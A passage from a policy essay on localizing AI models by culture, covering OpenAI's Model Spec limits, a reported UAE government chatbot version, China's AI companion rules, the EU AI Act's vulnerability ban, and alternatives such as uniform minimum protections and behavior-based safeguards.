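OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, sets limits on localization. It assigns each instruction a level of authority. The weakest instructions are guidelines, which a model can set aside because of the context or the user's history. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localization must not override anything above that level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI can also vary some stronger rules according to characteristics of the user, such as age.

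OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the edition as organized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the editions and found no change to the "red-line principles", the heading under which the 2025 edition limits localization. The new edition has more guidance on using what a model knows about a user, including a warning not to overgeneralize from it.

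The distinction between tone and substance is hard to apply to calibration cues. "Definitely 600 mg" and "probably 600 mg" differ both in tone and in the stated likelihood that the dose is right. The published policy doesn't make clear whether a developer could use a more doubtful phrase in Japanese than in English for the same answer. A developer could reasonably treat the model's estimated chance of being right as substance, which must stay the same everywhere, and the wording as tone, which may vary.

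### When governments define the culture

Localization can also serve a government that wants to control what people read. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati technology group, on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It was expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details weren't final at the time.

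Fluency in a dialect helps people understand an answer, but a political line requested by their government, rather than by them, may give them a false impression of what is true. People in the same country may disagree sharply about politics and religion, so their government's preferences are not good evidence of a shared culture.

OpenAI's best reply is its promise that, if the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ content might see a message that the request breaks local law. This is much better than a silent omission because users know to look elsewhere, but it doesn't help people who have no other source.

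OpenAI applies its bans on enabling persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation to every deployment, including those for governments, but its promises about disclosure and the balance of facts cover products it offers directly to consumers. Those promises might not cover a version for government employees, although the ordinary ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE.

### Laws on companions and vulnerable users

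China now has national rules for chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction. It released a draft at the end of 2025, aimed at addiction and other psychological harms, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. The final rules took effect on July 15, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes their main requirements:

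| Who is protected | What providers must do |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Make clear that the user is talking to an AI, let users leave easily, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence |
| Children | Offer no virtual partners or family members, and get a guardian's consent for other companion services if the child is under 14 |
| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use and display prominent safety warnings |
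| Users who show signs of dependence | Remind them that the content comes from an AI, and show how long they have used the service after every two hours of continuous use |

These protections vary with age and behavior, not with a user's ethnic group or inferred culture. Providers still have to monitor how people use the service, because they can't detect dependence otherwise. The rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they probably wouldn't cover the woman's question about a dose. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but the authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service.

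The same rules ban emotional manipulation and content that "violates socialist core values". Another country could copy the first ban, which protects users from companies, without the second, which gives the state power over what users can read.

The legal and policy site Just Security contrasts China's nationwide approach with a patchwork of American state laws that focus on children and suicide prevention. It argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages, ideally through federal law. This common protection wouldn't require anyone to decide whether Americans or Chinese people are more prone to dependence.

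European law comes closer to recognizing vulnerable groups. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation", as the legal blog Inside Privacy quotes it. The European Commission's examples include scams aimed at older people and predatory loan advertisements aimed at desperate people in low-income postcodes. The prohibition has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities must assess each case separately, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

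Nationality, language and culture aren't on that list. The Act's preamble does mention ethnic and religious minorities as people whose social or economic situation may make them vulnerable, so the prohibition could cover a company that exploited such a situation. But it applies only when a practice distorts people's behavior and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, and it doesn't require companies to design special safeguards for each group. If a company found that Brazilians responded strongly to humanlike chatbots, the prohibition wouldn't cover them on the basis of nationality alone, though the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation might still protect Brazilians in the EU.

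The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since December 2.

### Alternatives to sorting by culture

The simplest alternative is to give every user the same minimum protections. These might include a clear statement that the assistant is an AI, a source for any medical dose in a language the user can read, and protection from designs that encourage dependence. Nobody has to classify users, and regulators can check compliance in every country. The drawback is that protections strong enough for people who never check the assistant's answers will annoy those who always do. Regulators should also define the minimum partly by its results, because a poorly translated warning would otherwise meet the requirement. For example, they could require that most users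 in each language notice when a dose conflicts with the medicine's leaflet.

A developer could instead adapt protections to each user's behavior. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, nearly three-quarters of participants either opened web pages for every question or never did. Whether someone opened pages for the last few questions may therefore be a good predictor of whether they will for the next one. In the drone experiment, country did not predict checking well.

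Of the 2,000 users in the two imaginary countries above, 500 never check and 1,500 do. Suppose a system tracks users' behavior and correctly flags 70 percent of those who never check, but wrongly flags 20 percent of those who do.

| Who gets an extra prompt | Non-checkers reached (of 500) | Others interrupted (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 1,500 |
| Everyone in the first country | 300 | 700 |
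| People flagged by their behavior | 350 | 300 |

A less accurate system would still do better than nationality if it found more than 60 percent of the non-checkers and interrupted fewer than 47 percent of the others.

Tracking behavior also has problems. An assistant can detect whether the woman opens its source link but not whether she reads the leaflet in her kitchen. She might also be a nurse who already knows the dose. A record of everything she failed to check would itself be sensitive. A developer could use only the current conversation and delete the record afterwards, but the assistant would then have less information.

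Letting users choose their own settings avoids most of this guesswork. They could choose between short answers and answers with sources, or have the assistant ask for their answer before giving its own. But the people who overrely most may not realize it, and careful people may be the most likely to turn on extra checks. In the financial experiment with an AI that sometimes withheld advice, the effect of withholding it depended on how people rated their own expertise, so asking about expertise might help a developer choose default settings. But people often misjudge their expertise, so settings work better when they add to a minimum set of protections for everyone than when they replace it.

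Developers can also test safeguards in each market without having separate rules for each. Akbulut and colleagues made only minimal changes to their study design when they ran the persuasion experiments in three countries. Such tests are affordable for a large company. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an overreliance rate of 30 percent from one of 25 percent, a developer would need about this many people in each country, if each person responds to one wrong answer:

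$$n \approx 2.8^2 \times \frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

If a test found more overreliance in Turkey, the developer could look for other causes before attributing it to culture. The Turkish warning might be badly translated, the source links might lead to English pages, or the model might hedge less on wrong answers in Turkish. The developer could fix any of these for everyone who uses the assistant in Turkish, including the woman in Berlin if she switches to Turkish, without guessing where anyone comes from.
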